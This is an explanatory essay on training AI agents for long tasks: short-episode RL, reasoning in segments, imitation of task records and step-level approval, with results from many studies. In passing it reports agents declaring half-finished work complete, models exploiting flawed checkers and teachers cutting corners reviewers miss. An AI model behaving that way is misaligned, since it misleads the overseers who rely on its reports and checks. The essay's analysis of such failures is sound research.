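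Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is higher than the first-turn rate, so later turns must have been less reliable.

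There were two likely explanations for the drop in accuracy. The model might cope badly with any long record of earlier turns, or only with one that contained its own mistakes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns to include a chosen rate of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the record had no errors, and it fell further as they planted more. Larger models had the same problem. The researchers suggest that earlier errors lead to new ones because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has gone so far.

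Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it and could also complete far more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 without a chain of thought failed at four steps, while R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, managed more than 100. Among other 2025 models, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Part of R1's advantage is that it could write down intermediate totals. Still, DeepSeek's reasoning training used mainly single problems with checkable answers, so a developer could apparently train a model to complete this many steps without any long tool-using episodes.

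### Puzzles that differ only in length

Long tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so it is difficult to tell whether length itself is the obstacle. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built sets of tasks in which the rules and reasoning stay the same and only the number of actions changes. In Sudoku, for example, they varied the number of empty cells. They also used Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a traffic jam, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. According to the research index labindex, their main model was Qwen3-1.7B, and they ran checks on a larger one.

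Length alone destabilised training. *The Hidden Wall* (2026), WisPaper's summary of the study, describes steady improvement giving way to sudden collapse on the longer puzzles. As in other RL on long tasks, successes became rare, and the penalty for one late mistake also applied to the good steps before it. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) adds that an agent's chances of success can change abruptly within a run, for instance when a search fails, and that rare tokens can cause disproportionately large updates to the model. Both make the learning signal noisier.

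Kim and colleagues shortened the puzzles in two ways. They let the model take larger actions, such as filling three cells in one turn, which reduces thirty decisions to about ten. Letting the model choose how many cells to fill worked better than fixing the number. They also set subgoals, such as completing one three-by-three box, and rewarded each separately. Training became more stable and the models did better on long puzzles.

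A model trained on grids with 20 to 30 empty cells could also solve grids with 45. This roughly matches the compounding formula, which predicts that a model that completes 90% of 30-cell puzzles should complete about 85% of 45-cell puzzles if every step needs the same skill. The transfer did not extend to solving techniques that were missing from the training puzzles. WisPaper mentions the X-Wing, in which the positions of a digit in two rows rule it out elsewhere in two columns. Becoming more reliable at simpler moves would not teach a model this technique.

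For safety, subgoals have an advantage over larger actions because they give an overseer something definite to check. Larger actions reduce the number of steps but not the amount to review. If an agent moves the shop's entire customer database with a single command, a reviewer has as much to check as if the agent had used many commands.

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* gives a theoretical account of when training on short tasks should transfer to longer ones. An agent that has learned to reach nearby goals should also reach distant ones if it takes the same action towards a distant goal as it would towards a waypoint on the route. For example, somebody walking to the next town sets off the same way as if walking only to the first crossroads. Sudoku fits this condition well because a correct digit is correct however many cells remain, but software projects fit it less well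 because the longer-term goal can change the first actions. A programmer who needs a demonstration by Friday will design a shop's payment database differently from one who expects the shop to use it for ten years.

### Reasoning in short segments

*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that training on short episodes can prepare a model for long tasks. Its method is designed to let a model reason for hundreds of thousands of tokens without training it on any attempt of that length. Qu and colleagues later used the method to train QED-Nano.

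The model first receives a problem and writes up to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning, normally ending in an answer. It then condenses that reasoning into a summary of one or two paragraphs. The program throws the reasoning away. In the next round, the model sees only the problem and the summary, and it can check the earlier result, refine it or try something else. Each later summary combines the previous summary with the new reasoning:

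reasoningₜ = model(problem, summaryₜ₋₁)

summaryₜ = model(problem, reasoningₜ, summaryₜ₋₁)

The model can write about 192,000 tokens of reasoning over twelve rounds, but never more than 16,000 in one round. The model's input in round twelve also looks much like its input in round two, which keeps it close to situations it was trained on.

For each training problem, Wu and colleagues run three rounds, pick two of the resulting summaries, and have the model write eight new continuations from each. They reward each continuation for the correctness of its own final answer and don't score the summaries. No reward passes back to earlier rounds, so the credit horizon is a single segment.

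A second stage stores old summaries and starts new attempts from them, so each pass through the problems can reach three rounds deeper than the last. After four passes, the model may be practising round twelve without having to generate twelve rounds in a single attempt.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with other versions of Qwen3-4B. HMMT is a mathematics contest, and FrontierScience consists of expert-written problems in physics, chemistry and biology:

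| Model and method | AIME 2025 | HMMT, November 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0% | 39.8% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| Starting model with Reasoning Cache | 59.4% | 56.7% | 46.3% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary RL, then Reasoning Cache | 66.0% | 60.2% | 53.4% | 33.5% |
| Reasoning Cache in training and use | 74.9% | 66.3% | 58.0% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one long answer | 81.3% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 25.7% |

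The versions with Reasoning Cache had 192,000 tokens for the first two tests and 256,000 for the others. Given 512,000 tokens, 32 times the length of a training segment, the trained model reached nearly 70% on HMMT. Wu and colleagues report that earlier efforts to make a model keep writing stopped helping at three or four times the training length. Ordinary RL rewards only attempts that finish within the token limit, so the model learns to end its answer near that limit even if it hasn't solved the problem. Capping the length of agent training episodes might teach a similar habit, and agents already tend to declare half-finished work complete.

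Much of the extra endurance came from the way the software ran the model, which a restriction on training wouldn't affect. Of the 26.5-point gain on HMMT, 16.9 points came from using the method on the untrained model, 3.5 from adding ordinary RL, and 6.1 from training on summaries. On the science problems, which were outside the training subject, training on summaries added less than a point over ordinary RL.

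The method also helped on problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 independent attempts. The starting model had about a 20% chance of solving one of these problems within 16 attempts when it used Reasoning Cache, and the trained model had a nearly 35% chance.

Summaries that recorded only an answer worked badly, and those of at least two paragraphs worked best. Passing on the complete reasoning was worse than summarising it, partly because useless detail distracted the model. When segments were limited to 8,000 tokens, a fifth of them ended before the model had finished, which did little harm. At 4,000 tokens, nearly half did, and the summaries contained so little progress that the model tended to start again. A specialist reasoning model gained less than the ordinary one because it sometimes ignored its summaries or left key points out of them.

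It is harder to see how this would work for long projects. On a mathematical problem, the model can attempt the entire task in every segment, and a program can check the answer each time. An agent that spends 16,000 tokens on a new payment system will have built only part of it, so there is no final result to score. Wu and colleagues also assume that each round usually makes progress. A model working on a mathematical problem can recover from a bad line of argument by discarding it, but discarding an agent's reasoning does not restore a customer record the agent has deleted.

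Cursor's Composer handles the gap between segments differently, by applying the final reward to every summary in the chain. Yanxi Chen and six co-authors (2026) do something similar for agents that stay in one environment for a long time. Their agent alternates between solving tasks and updating its notes, and RL covers the full sequence. This directly rewards notes that help later, but it means the training episodes are no longer short.

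### Chaining short problems together

Two other methods combine short problems into longer ones for training. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, linked school math problems so that each answer supplies a number for the next. In one chain, the $10 a babysitter earns determines the price of a wallet, and the $5 still needed to buy it determines how many pages a man writes in each letter. The model sees the complete chain and earns a reward only for the last answer.

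Their results also show how badly the compounding formula can fail. The starting model, with 3 billion parameters, solved single problems 82.8% of the time. Two independent problems in a row should therefore have succeeded 68.5% of the time, and three 56.7%. The actual figures were 35.1% and 20.1%. Getting a number from one problem into the next was evidently a difficulty of its own. Motwani and colleagues add a term for this:

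sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

Here sⱼ is the probability that every answer through problem j is correct, p is the success rate on a single problem, and σⱼ is the reliability of whatever else a chain of that length demands. For the second problem, σ is about 0.51, so the link was less reliable than the arithmetic. Some of that unreliability may come from the unusual numbers that chaining can produce, such as an implausible page count for a letter.

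RL on single problems did little for σ. It raised accuracy on chains of two only from 35.1% to 39.4% and gave no improvement on longer ones. Training on chains of five from the start didn't help either, because successes were too rare. What worked was lengthening the chains in stages:

| Length of chain tested | Before RL | After training on all shorter lengths | After training up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
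| 4 problems | 6.7% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| 5 problems | 3.6% | 9.2% | 9.8% |

The model made about 90% of its gain on chains of five problems before it had trained on any chain that long. So training did transfer to longer chains, but only to those one problem longer than the model had practised, and it still failed on nine in ten of them. *Composition-RL* found similar transfer from pairs of problems to chains of three.

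*R-Horizon* (2025) applies the same idea to larger reasoning models, joining problems into sequences in which later problems depend on earlier ones, for both testing and training. Models trained this way became more accurate and divided their reasoning more sensibly among the problems.

Neither method restricts episode length. Each new link lengthens the episode, and the reward for the last answer applies to every step back to the first problem. A chain of five school problems is probably a few thousand tokens at most, so a developer with a cap of 30,000 tokens could easily copy Motwani and colleagues. Applied to software, the same approach would lead from one bug to a set of linked bugs and eventually to a project. By then the developer would be doing long-horizon RL and would have saved only the trouble of finding long tasks.

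### A limit that moves with the agent

Many agent training runs already start with short episodes. *Long-MDR* begins with a small budget of tool calls and increases it to 75 turns, since a model early in training that has lost track of its research gains little from fifty more searches. *Long-MDR* also reports a run that allowed all 75 turns from the start. Its test results were about as good early on as those with a limit of 25, but then declined.

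Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, compared several ways of setting the limit. They trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps such as email and shopping, and on BFCL, which tests function calls over several turns. The average success rates were:

| Limit on turns in training | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
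|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Rising steadily from 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Rising in stages from 15 to 50 | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Adaptive | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

A tight fixed limit on turns lowered AppWorld scores by about 9 or 10 points relative to a loose one. On BFCL, where the tasks are shorter, the tight limit raised scores by about 5 or 6 points, and training with the loose limit was unstable. The adaptive limit scored highest in every column. To set it, the program takes the length that 90% of the agent's recent successes stayed within, adds ten turns to get a target, and moves the current limit a tenth of the way towards that target. If the limit is 15 and 90% of recent successes took 14 turns or fewer, the target is 24 and the new limit is 15.9.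 In tests on AppWorld, the limit rose from a start of 10, fell from a start of 50, and settled between those values both times.

With fixed turn limits, Zhang and colleagues found that results were much the same for any limit from 30 to 60 turns on AppWorld and from 20 to 50 on BFCL. A developer with a cap of 30 turns would thus have lost almost no performance on either benchmark, because most of the tasks fit within 30 turns. On a benchmark of 500-turn projects, results would presumably level off at a higher limit.

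Like the rising limit in *KLong*, an adaptive limit keeps episodes short only if the developer also sets a ceiling.

### When the next few steps look different

The clearest failure of transfer comes from very simple office work. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences of 4, 8 or 16 table operations, such as sorting rows or selecting columns. At each step, the model saw the tables produced so far and two possible actions, one of them correct. It could make twice as many calls as the task required, which left room for mistakes.

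A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 4-step tasks completed 20 out of 20 new ones. It completed 5 out of 20 at eight steps and none at sixteen. Nie and colleagues then gave the same model only the tables it needed for the next action:

| Model | Tables shown | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, trained on 4-step tasks | All | 5/20 | 0/20 |
| 1.7B, trained on 4-step tasks | Only those needed next | 20/20 | 18/20 |
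| 1.7B, trained at the tested length | All | 20/20 | 17/20 |
| 27B, not trained on these tasks | All | 19/20 | 16/20 |

The short training had taught the model to choose the right action, but only when its surroundings looked familiar. From the fifth step on, with all the tables in view, it picked the correct option 69% of the time in 8-step tasks and 50% of the time in 16-step tasks, which is no better than guessing between two options. At 69% accuracy per step, the model would get the last four steps of an 8-step task all correct about 22% of the time, close to the 5 out of 20 tasks it completed. The compounding formula therefore predicts the result quite well when it uses the accuracy of the later steps.

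Nie and colleagues trained the models to imitate correct actions, so their experiment doesn't involve RL's difficulties with rare successes and blaming the wrong actions. The test program also used the correct next action to choose which tables to show, so the reduced view gave the model a hint that its own notes might not contain. Hiding information in training can also make a model fail when that information is visible. In each of three training runs, models trained on 16-step tasks with the reduced view completed all 50 new tasks in that view but none with every table showing. A developer that relied on tidy summaries in training would need to provide equally tidy summaries when the model is used.

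Most training and testing resets the environment between tasks, so the agent never has to work with its earlier files and mistakes, as it often would in real work. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, describes a paper that removes the reset, *No Reset* by Romain Froger and colleagues. It turns two benchmarks, one of them the software test SWE-Bench Pro, into continuous sessions in which conversation, memory and files carry over. Agents that did well on separate tasks were noticeably less reliable in these sessions. Training them with RL on sequences of tasks helped, including on kinds of task they hadn't trained on. This counts against training on short episodes, but Voss gives no scores, so it is unclear how large the decline or the recovery was.

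Starting fresh partway through a long task doesn't always help. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, reports an experiment that reset an agent's working environment once, partway through. The reset helped agents that had been doing badly but hurt those that had been doing well, since it removed useful work along with the clutter. The agents also took fewer steps per request as the analysis went on. They explored and checked less and relied more on their earlier work, which would leave an early mistake in place for longer.

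This problem is worse for robots, because they can knock an object somewhere they can't reach. In *CRONOS* (2026), which studies robot training with few resets, a robot in such a state can no longer finish its task and earns zero reward, however sensible its actions. Only forced resets of these scenes produced a lasting improvement. Methods that tried to teach the robot to restore the scene itself didn't solve the problem. A software agent has more ways to undo its actions, but a sent email or a completed payment leaves it in much the same position.

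### From puzzles to frontier systems

In these experiments, training on short episodes carried over to longer tasks when each step needed a familiar skill and the model received a clear description of the task's current state. It also helped that mistakes could be corrected. A frontier model working on a software project may meet some of these conditions better than the small models did, and others less well.

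A frontier model's size probably helps it finish tasks longer than those it trained on. In Nie and colleagues' tests, a 27-billion-parameter model with no training on table operations completed 16 of the 20 longest tasks, while the small model trained on short episodes completed none. Frontier models are many times larger still. They also reason before acting, which protected models from the effects of their earlier errors in the running-total test. A small model's failure to extend from four steps to eight is therefore weak evidence about whether a frontier model could extend from half-hour tasks to hour-long ones.

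Agents that can recover from mistakes can also finish longer tasks. If an agent goes wrong on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs 95% of those mistakes, only 0.05% of its steps leave an unrepaired mistake. It then has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 1,386 steps, compared with 69 steps without recovery. MiniMax's M4 made over 4,000 tool calls while building its browser. Without recovery, it would have needed a success rate of about 99.98% per call for a 50% chance of finishing, which is hard to believe of any current agent. Short episodes can teach recovery as long as the mistake and its consequences both fit inside the episode.

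Many mistakes don't show up until after a short training episode has ended. Suppose an agent is asked to stop an online shop from charging customers twice, and it does so by rejecting any second payment of the same amount by the same customer on the same day. The tests pass and the episode ends with a full reward. Three weeks later, a customer tries to buy two identical gift cards in separate orders on the same day, and the shop rejects the second. An agent trained on episodes of twenty tool calls never sees this failure. It might still have learned from pretraining that this kind of fix is bad, since many programmers complain about it online. But if it hasn't, becoming more reliable over twenty calls won't teach it that.

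Going from half-hour training episodes to a 24-hour run also means extrapolating by a factor of 48, much further than in most of the experiments. The increase from 30 empty cells to 45, for example, is a factor of 1.5. Only Reasoning Cache came close to 48, and it did so in contest mathematics. In their survey of long-horizon agents, Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether reliability on long tasks improves with scale at all.

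For a developer restricted to short episodes, the most promising idea may be the store of old summaries in Reasoning Cache, because it allows a short episode to start late in the work. A developer could let an agent work on a project for a week without training on the outcome, save its state at many points, and then run twenty-call training episodes from each one. The agent would practise the late stages of a project, including dealing with accumulated clutter and old mistakes, while staying under a strict cap. In mathematics, the saved state is a paragraph or two of text, and a program can mark the answer at the end of every segment. But in a software project, the saved state would be an entire unfinished code base, and the developer would need a way to judge whether the next twenty calls had improved it without waiting for the project's outcome.

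## Can imitating long task records replace reinforcement learning on them?

A developer that won't run RL on long tasks can still train a model to imitate records of long tasks carried out by others. A cap on RL episodes doesn't forbid this. In 2026, several small open models made large gains this way, sometimes larger than similar models made with RL. But the records mostly came from stronger models, whose developers use RL on tool-using tasks.

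A record, which researchers call a trajectory, contains the request and everything the agent thought, did and saw. For the online shop's double charges, it might show an agent reading the payment logs, suspecting the customer's bank, ruling that out and repairing the code that retries failed payments. In supervised fine-tuning, the student model reads the record up to some point and predicts what the agent wrote next. Training reduces the same kind of loss as in pretraining, but only on the tokens the agent wrote, not on tool output. The student never acts during training and gets no reward or other signal about whether the repair worked, so it learns to write the mistaken theory about the bank as readily as the code that fixed the fault.

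Records can be longer than the student's context window, so *KLong* cuts them into overlapping pieces, each beginning with the task and the material the agent read at the start. After this training, the model's average run lengthened from 115 turns to 733.

### How an imitator's errors can grow

The classic objection to imitation predates language models. A car that learns to steer by copying a good driver sees examples only from the middle of the road. Once it drifts towards the edge, no example covers its situation, so it is likely to steer badly again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the limit as

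imitator's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

where T is the number of steps, ε is the imitator's error rate in situations the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The square appears because the imitator has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost is at most 2.5 over 50 steps but can reach 250 over 500.

This is a worst case, though on some problems errors do grow in proportion to T²ε. Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger, in which the imitator acts and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. If any single mistake would add at most u errors in total were the expert to take over afterward, the imitator makes about uTε extra errors, which grows only in proportion to the task's length. DAgger needs an expert available throughout training, so a fixed collection of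 records is not enough.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, are more optimistic about the logarithmic loss used for language models. The losses for the separate steps add up to the loss for the whole run, so training on complete records discourages the student from going astray anywhere in them. Suppose the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, and the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation. The student's expected shortfall is then at most roughly

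ln N / n

where N is the number of different behaviours the student could have learned and n is the number of records. The length of the task doesn't appear. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the student fell no further behind its teacher when the task got longer.

The result requires the same model to act at every step, which is true of language models. It also requires that the student can reproduce the teacher's behaviour exactly, which is doubtful when a model with 8 billion parameters copies one with 685 billion. Language models also act partly at random, and quadratic growth can then return if every step earns its own reward. Agents' records have one advantage over the good driver's, since they often show mistakes and how the agent recovered.

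### Gains from imitation alone

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes TerminalHorizon, a system that automatically builds long tasks from real professional problems. Before the system accepts a task, an agent that did not help build the task tries to solve it. This can reveal that the environment already contains most of the answer. For example, the function the agent was supposed to write may already exist, so the agent only has to change a constant. The system then rebuilds the task so that the agent has to do that work. It also extends accepted tasks with new requirements that depend on earlier results.

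The system produced 1,535 tasks in 25 fields. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each one twice, and Zou and colleagues kept 2,852 of the records, which averaged 53 turns. On tasks from nine other open collections, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged between 4 and 16 turns. Training Qwen3.5-27B to imitate the records raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 41.6% to 55.8%, and its scores on 11 other benchmarks also rose. Its score on AutomationBench, a test of office automation, rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. On the 2025 AIME contest, it rose from 86.7% to 93.3%, which is two more problems out of thirty.

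The training also seems to have made the model more persistent. In one test, each model had 12 hours to improve a method for merging three-dimensional scans. The original model stopped after 12 minutes because it had scored well on a measure of its own design. The trained model found that this kind of measure missed parts of the scene, kept experimenting, and finished with a hidden score 27% higher. This is a single case, but stopping early is a common failure on long tasks.

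In a sample of 100 tasks, the teacher succeeded only half the time, yet Zou and colleagues kept 93% of all its attempts. If the sample is representative, nearly half of the records the student copied were failures. A strong agent's failed attempt can still contain many sensible steps, and the student can learn from them by imitation even when an outcome reward would give the attempt zero.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a larger project, trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 records from GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model. Its average score on seven agent benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. The team also tested each design choice separately. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of five possible teachers but produced the worst student. One possible reason is that OpenAI doesn't reveal its models' full reasoning, so the records may have left out much of what a student needs. Collecting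 more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping somewhere above 30,000 records, but rewriting some of the tasks to add variety allowed further gains.

### Comparison with RL

The obvious rival is TMax, a method for training terminal agents by RL with a reward that depends only on the outcome. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, trained on 13,565 generated tasks, with at most 64 tool calls and about 65,000 tokens per episode. These are scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

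| Finished model | Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalHorizon-27B | Qwen3.5-27B | Imitation, 2,852 records | 41.6% | 55.8% |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | Qwen3-32B | Imitation, 100,000 records | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| TMax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | RL | 21.0% | 33.0% |
| TMax-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | RL | 42.7% | 44.9% |

At 27 billion parameters, imitation added 14 points and RL added 2. That comparison is unfair to RL because TMax-27B started from a newer generation of Qwen, and Ivison and colleagues think Qwen's developers had already made most of the easy improvements. The two teams also used different scaffolds. None of the starting models is strictly a base model. Qwen3.5-27B already scored 93% on the 2024 AIME, so it had presumably had plenty of RL before the imitation training.

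Comparisons that start both methods from the same model give conflicting results. In Raoof and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-32B averaged 44.8% on the seven benchmarks after imitation training, while two models that other teams trained from it with RL averaged about 27%. But the RL runs used 4,500 examples, less than a twentieth as many, and had no stronger agent to copy. Ivison and colleagues found that RL did better with Qwen3.5-9B. On an easier version of Terminal-Bench, training the model to imitate one collection of records lowered its score from about 42% to 36%, and a second collection lowered it to 31%, though the margins of error were wide. With a later scaffold, RL raised the score from 49% to 66%.

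The same two collections improved the older and weaker Qwen3-8B. Records therefore seem to become less useful as students improve, so a developer has to keep finding better ones. A weak teacher can't fully explain this, because one of the collections came from Qwen3.6-27B, whose Terminal-Bench score is twice the newer student's.

RL results also depend heavily on the quality of the tasks. Ivison and colleagues had another model inspect their first set, and it judged that 76% of the automatic checks were too weak to enforce a correct solution. Repairing the tasks added 6 points on the easier benchmark. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that RL on only about 30% of TMax's original tasks, selected for quality, gave larger gains than the original TMax. The modest scores in the table are therefore poor evidence of a limit on what RL can achieve. Imitation avoids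 the problem of weak checks because it can use a record even when nobody can reliably check the result.

Imitation and RL also work well together. When Raoof and colleagues applied RL directly to Qwen3-8B, its average score on three benchmarks rose from 2.7% to only 3.6%, because the model rarely succeeded at any task. When they first trained the model to imitate some records, RL raised its average from 15.1% to 21.7%. On the full set of seven benchmarks, a model trained on 10,000 records and then with RL on 5,000 tasks scored 27.9%, about the same as one trained on 100,000 records alone.

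Of eight sources of RL tasks, the one that worked best was a set of self-contained programming problems whose solutions average about 20 lines. These problems don't require searching a code base or editing several files, yet RL on them raised the model's score on real software bugs from 24% to 36%. Tasks built from real code bases worked less well, although the model had already been trained to imitate records from one of those sources. At least at this small scale, a developer with a cap on episodes could therefore use records to teach the model how to carry out long tasks, and RL on short problems to make it more reliable.

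### How much of a long record to copy

Longer records cost more to train on, and the end of a record may be harder to learn from than the beginning. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained Qwen3-8B on the same DeepSeek-V3.2 records cut off at four different lengths, then gave each version eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench 1.0:

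| Tokens kept per record | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 24 | 78 | 10 hours |
| 8,000 | 25 | 97 | 22 hours |
| 12,000 | 29 | 111 | 35 hours |
| 16,000 | 26 | 110 | 51 hours |

The model trained on the shortest pieces tended to stop too early. Keeping 12,000 tokens was clearly better than keeping 4,000, but its advantage over keeping 16,000 was less clear. The 16,000-token model solved fewer different tasks but succeeded just as often overall, because it was more consistent on the tasks it could do.

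Dang and colleagues suggest that a short extract leaves out the late stages of the work, such as checking and recovery, but that the same number of records covers each kind of late-stage situation more thinly, because agents' histories have diverged by then. The later parts did help in a second experiment, which trained the student first on the opening parts and then only on the later parts it already found fairly predictable. At 16,000 tokens, this raised successful attempts from 110 to 126, and using half of the longer material still gave 122.

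Even 16,000 tokens is short for an agent's task record, and the best length for a small student model is weak evidence about the best length for larger ones. Zou and colleagues allowed up to 262,000 tokens per record and saw gains in models with up to 122 billion parameters.

### Long records in pretraining data

Developers can also put long records into pretraining, but the usual pretraining data are so large and varied that nobody knows how many such records a model has already seen. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on an invented world. The model must make a target item by combining ingredients according to recipes it has learned. To make a "starquench vial", for example, it first combines a mithril lump and a sylph filament into spring jelly, and it finishes on turn 15.

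The researchers, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called tasks of up to 5 steps short, those of 6 to 8 steps medium, and those of 9 or more long. They counted a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded:

| Records in pretraining | Short tasks | Medium tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short only | 93.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Short, plus 5% of the medium ones | 93.8% | 51.9% | 1.3% |
| Short and medium | 98.3% | not listed here | 2.7% |
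| Short and medium, plus 5% of the long ones | not listed here | not listed here | 11.5% |
| Short and medium, plus 50% of the long ones | 98.5% | 90.0% | 78.5% |

With all the short and medium records, the model succeeded in 88% of its single attempts at medium tasks. Adding 5% of the long records cut that to 42%, and this model solved 91% of short tasks and 47% of medium ones within eight attempts. The drop is hard to explain, so the individual figures may be noisy, but the overall pattern is still clear. Knowing every recipe was not enough for the model to chain them together. A few longer examples helped a great deal, but mainly with tasks of the length they showed, and medium examples barely helped with long tasks.

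Men and colleagues generated these records directly from the recipes, so they needed no trained agent and could control the records' quality. When half of the record styles showed careless choices, average success per attempt across the three lengths fell from 79% to 26%, and success on long tasks fell below 1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failed attempts evidently did much less harm to TerminalHorizon's student, probably because they contained far more good decisions than the careless records.

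Men and colleagues also tried to repair the damaged models with on-policy distillation, a relative of DAgger. The student attempts the task itself and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token. When two-thirds of the styles were careless, GRPO on long tasks didn't help, while distillation raised average success from 15% to 34%. Distillation on short tasks alone did just as well. Either way, the model succeeded in only about 5% of attempts at long tasks. The method also assumes a teacher that is nearly always right.

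### Who produced the records?

TerminalHorizon's records came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenThoughts-Agent's from GLM-4.7, and *KLong*'s from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The developers of all three models use RL to train agents. Imitation therefore only saved the student models' developers from repeating a kind of training that others had already done.

Copying can still make training somewhat safer. The developer can inspect the records before training on them, and the records stay fixed, whereas a model in RL can learn to exploit a flawed checker. But even TerminalHorizon's small collection contains about 150,000 turns, so reading it thoroughly would take a lot of work. If the teacher cuts corners in ways that reviewers miss, the student will be trained on those shortcuts too.

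A model trained by imitation also tends to remain weaker than the teacher model it copies. *KLong* reports that its model scored 38.6 on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, before training on the long task records. It scored 55.9 afterwards and 62.6 after further RL with time limits. The teacher scored 69.8, so imitation closed a little over half of the original gap and RL about another fifth. The final model beat the teacher on 8 of the 20 papers, so the teacher's score isn't a strict limit, especially if the developer copies only the teacher's best attempts. But a developer that already has the strongest model has no better one to copy.

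RL depends much less on a stronger model than imitation does. Ivison and colleagues used a stronger model to write TMax's tasks, but they also had Qwen3.5-9B write and repair 3,100 tasks for its own training. RL on those tasks raised Qwen's score on the easier benchmark from 49% to 62%, compared with 66% after RL on the stronger model's tasks.

### Records from untrained models and from people

A developer could let a model with no long-horizon RL attempt many long tasks, keep the successes and train on those. This looks like imitation, but the selection brings the outcome back in. For each attempt, the training loss becomes

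loss = −R × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gives to the successive tokens it wrote in the attempt, and R is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. That is a simple form of RL with an outcome reward, and it credits every action in a successful attempt, back to the first. One round of it is much milder than thousands of RL updates, but a developer that repeated the process would be doing long-horizon RL under another name. A rule that limits the credit horizon should therefore cover filtering by final result too.

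It also needs enough successes. Qwen3-8B solves about 1.5% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. At that rate, it would need about 190,000 attempts to collect as many successful records as TerminalHorizon has records in total, and most of those successes would come from the easiest tasks. Keeping the failures as well would remove the need for an outcome reward, but a weak model's failures may be more like the careless records that ruined long-task performance in the invented world.

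People are the other possible source of records, and a large company could afford to pay them. If each record took a professional one day at $1,000, then 2,852 records would cost about $2.9 million and 100,000 would cost $100 million. It is less certain that a model could learn well from these records. Dang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned better from answers written by other models than from human ones, largely because the model-written answers were more predictable to them. That work mostly tested single answers, and comparable evidence for long projects is lacking. Human records also tend to omit the thinking. A programmer's saved changes show that she rewrote the shop's payment code, but not the three explanations she rejected first.

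People also make different mistakes from models, so their records may not show how to recover from a model's mistakes. A developer could deal with this as Ross and colleagues did, by letting the agent work and having an expert supply the right action wherever it went wrong. Those corrections would come from a person rather than an RL-trained teacher and would cover the situations the agent gets into. But the expert has to notice each mistake at the time, and some, like the repair that blocked a second gift-card order, show up only weeks later.

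## Can approval of each step replace reward for the final outcome?

An expert can score each action an agent takes instead of demonstrating the right one, and training can use those scores in place of a reward for the final result. Episodes can still be any length, because the method restricts the credit horizon, which is how much later a result can come and still count toward an action's reward. In small experiments this has prevented cheating, and a similar method beat ordinary outcome reward on one set of visual tasks. But many of the 2026 systems that score agents step by step also let the final result influence the scores.

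### Supervising process instead of outcomes

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a lab that was working on AI for literature reviews, contrasts supervising a system's outcomes with supervising its process. Under outcome supervision, a developer adjusts the system according to how its results turn out, while under process supervision the developer asks whether each piece of the work is the right thing to do. Engineers relied on process for the James Webb Space Telescope. They expected it to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold.

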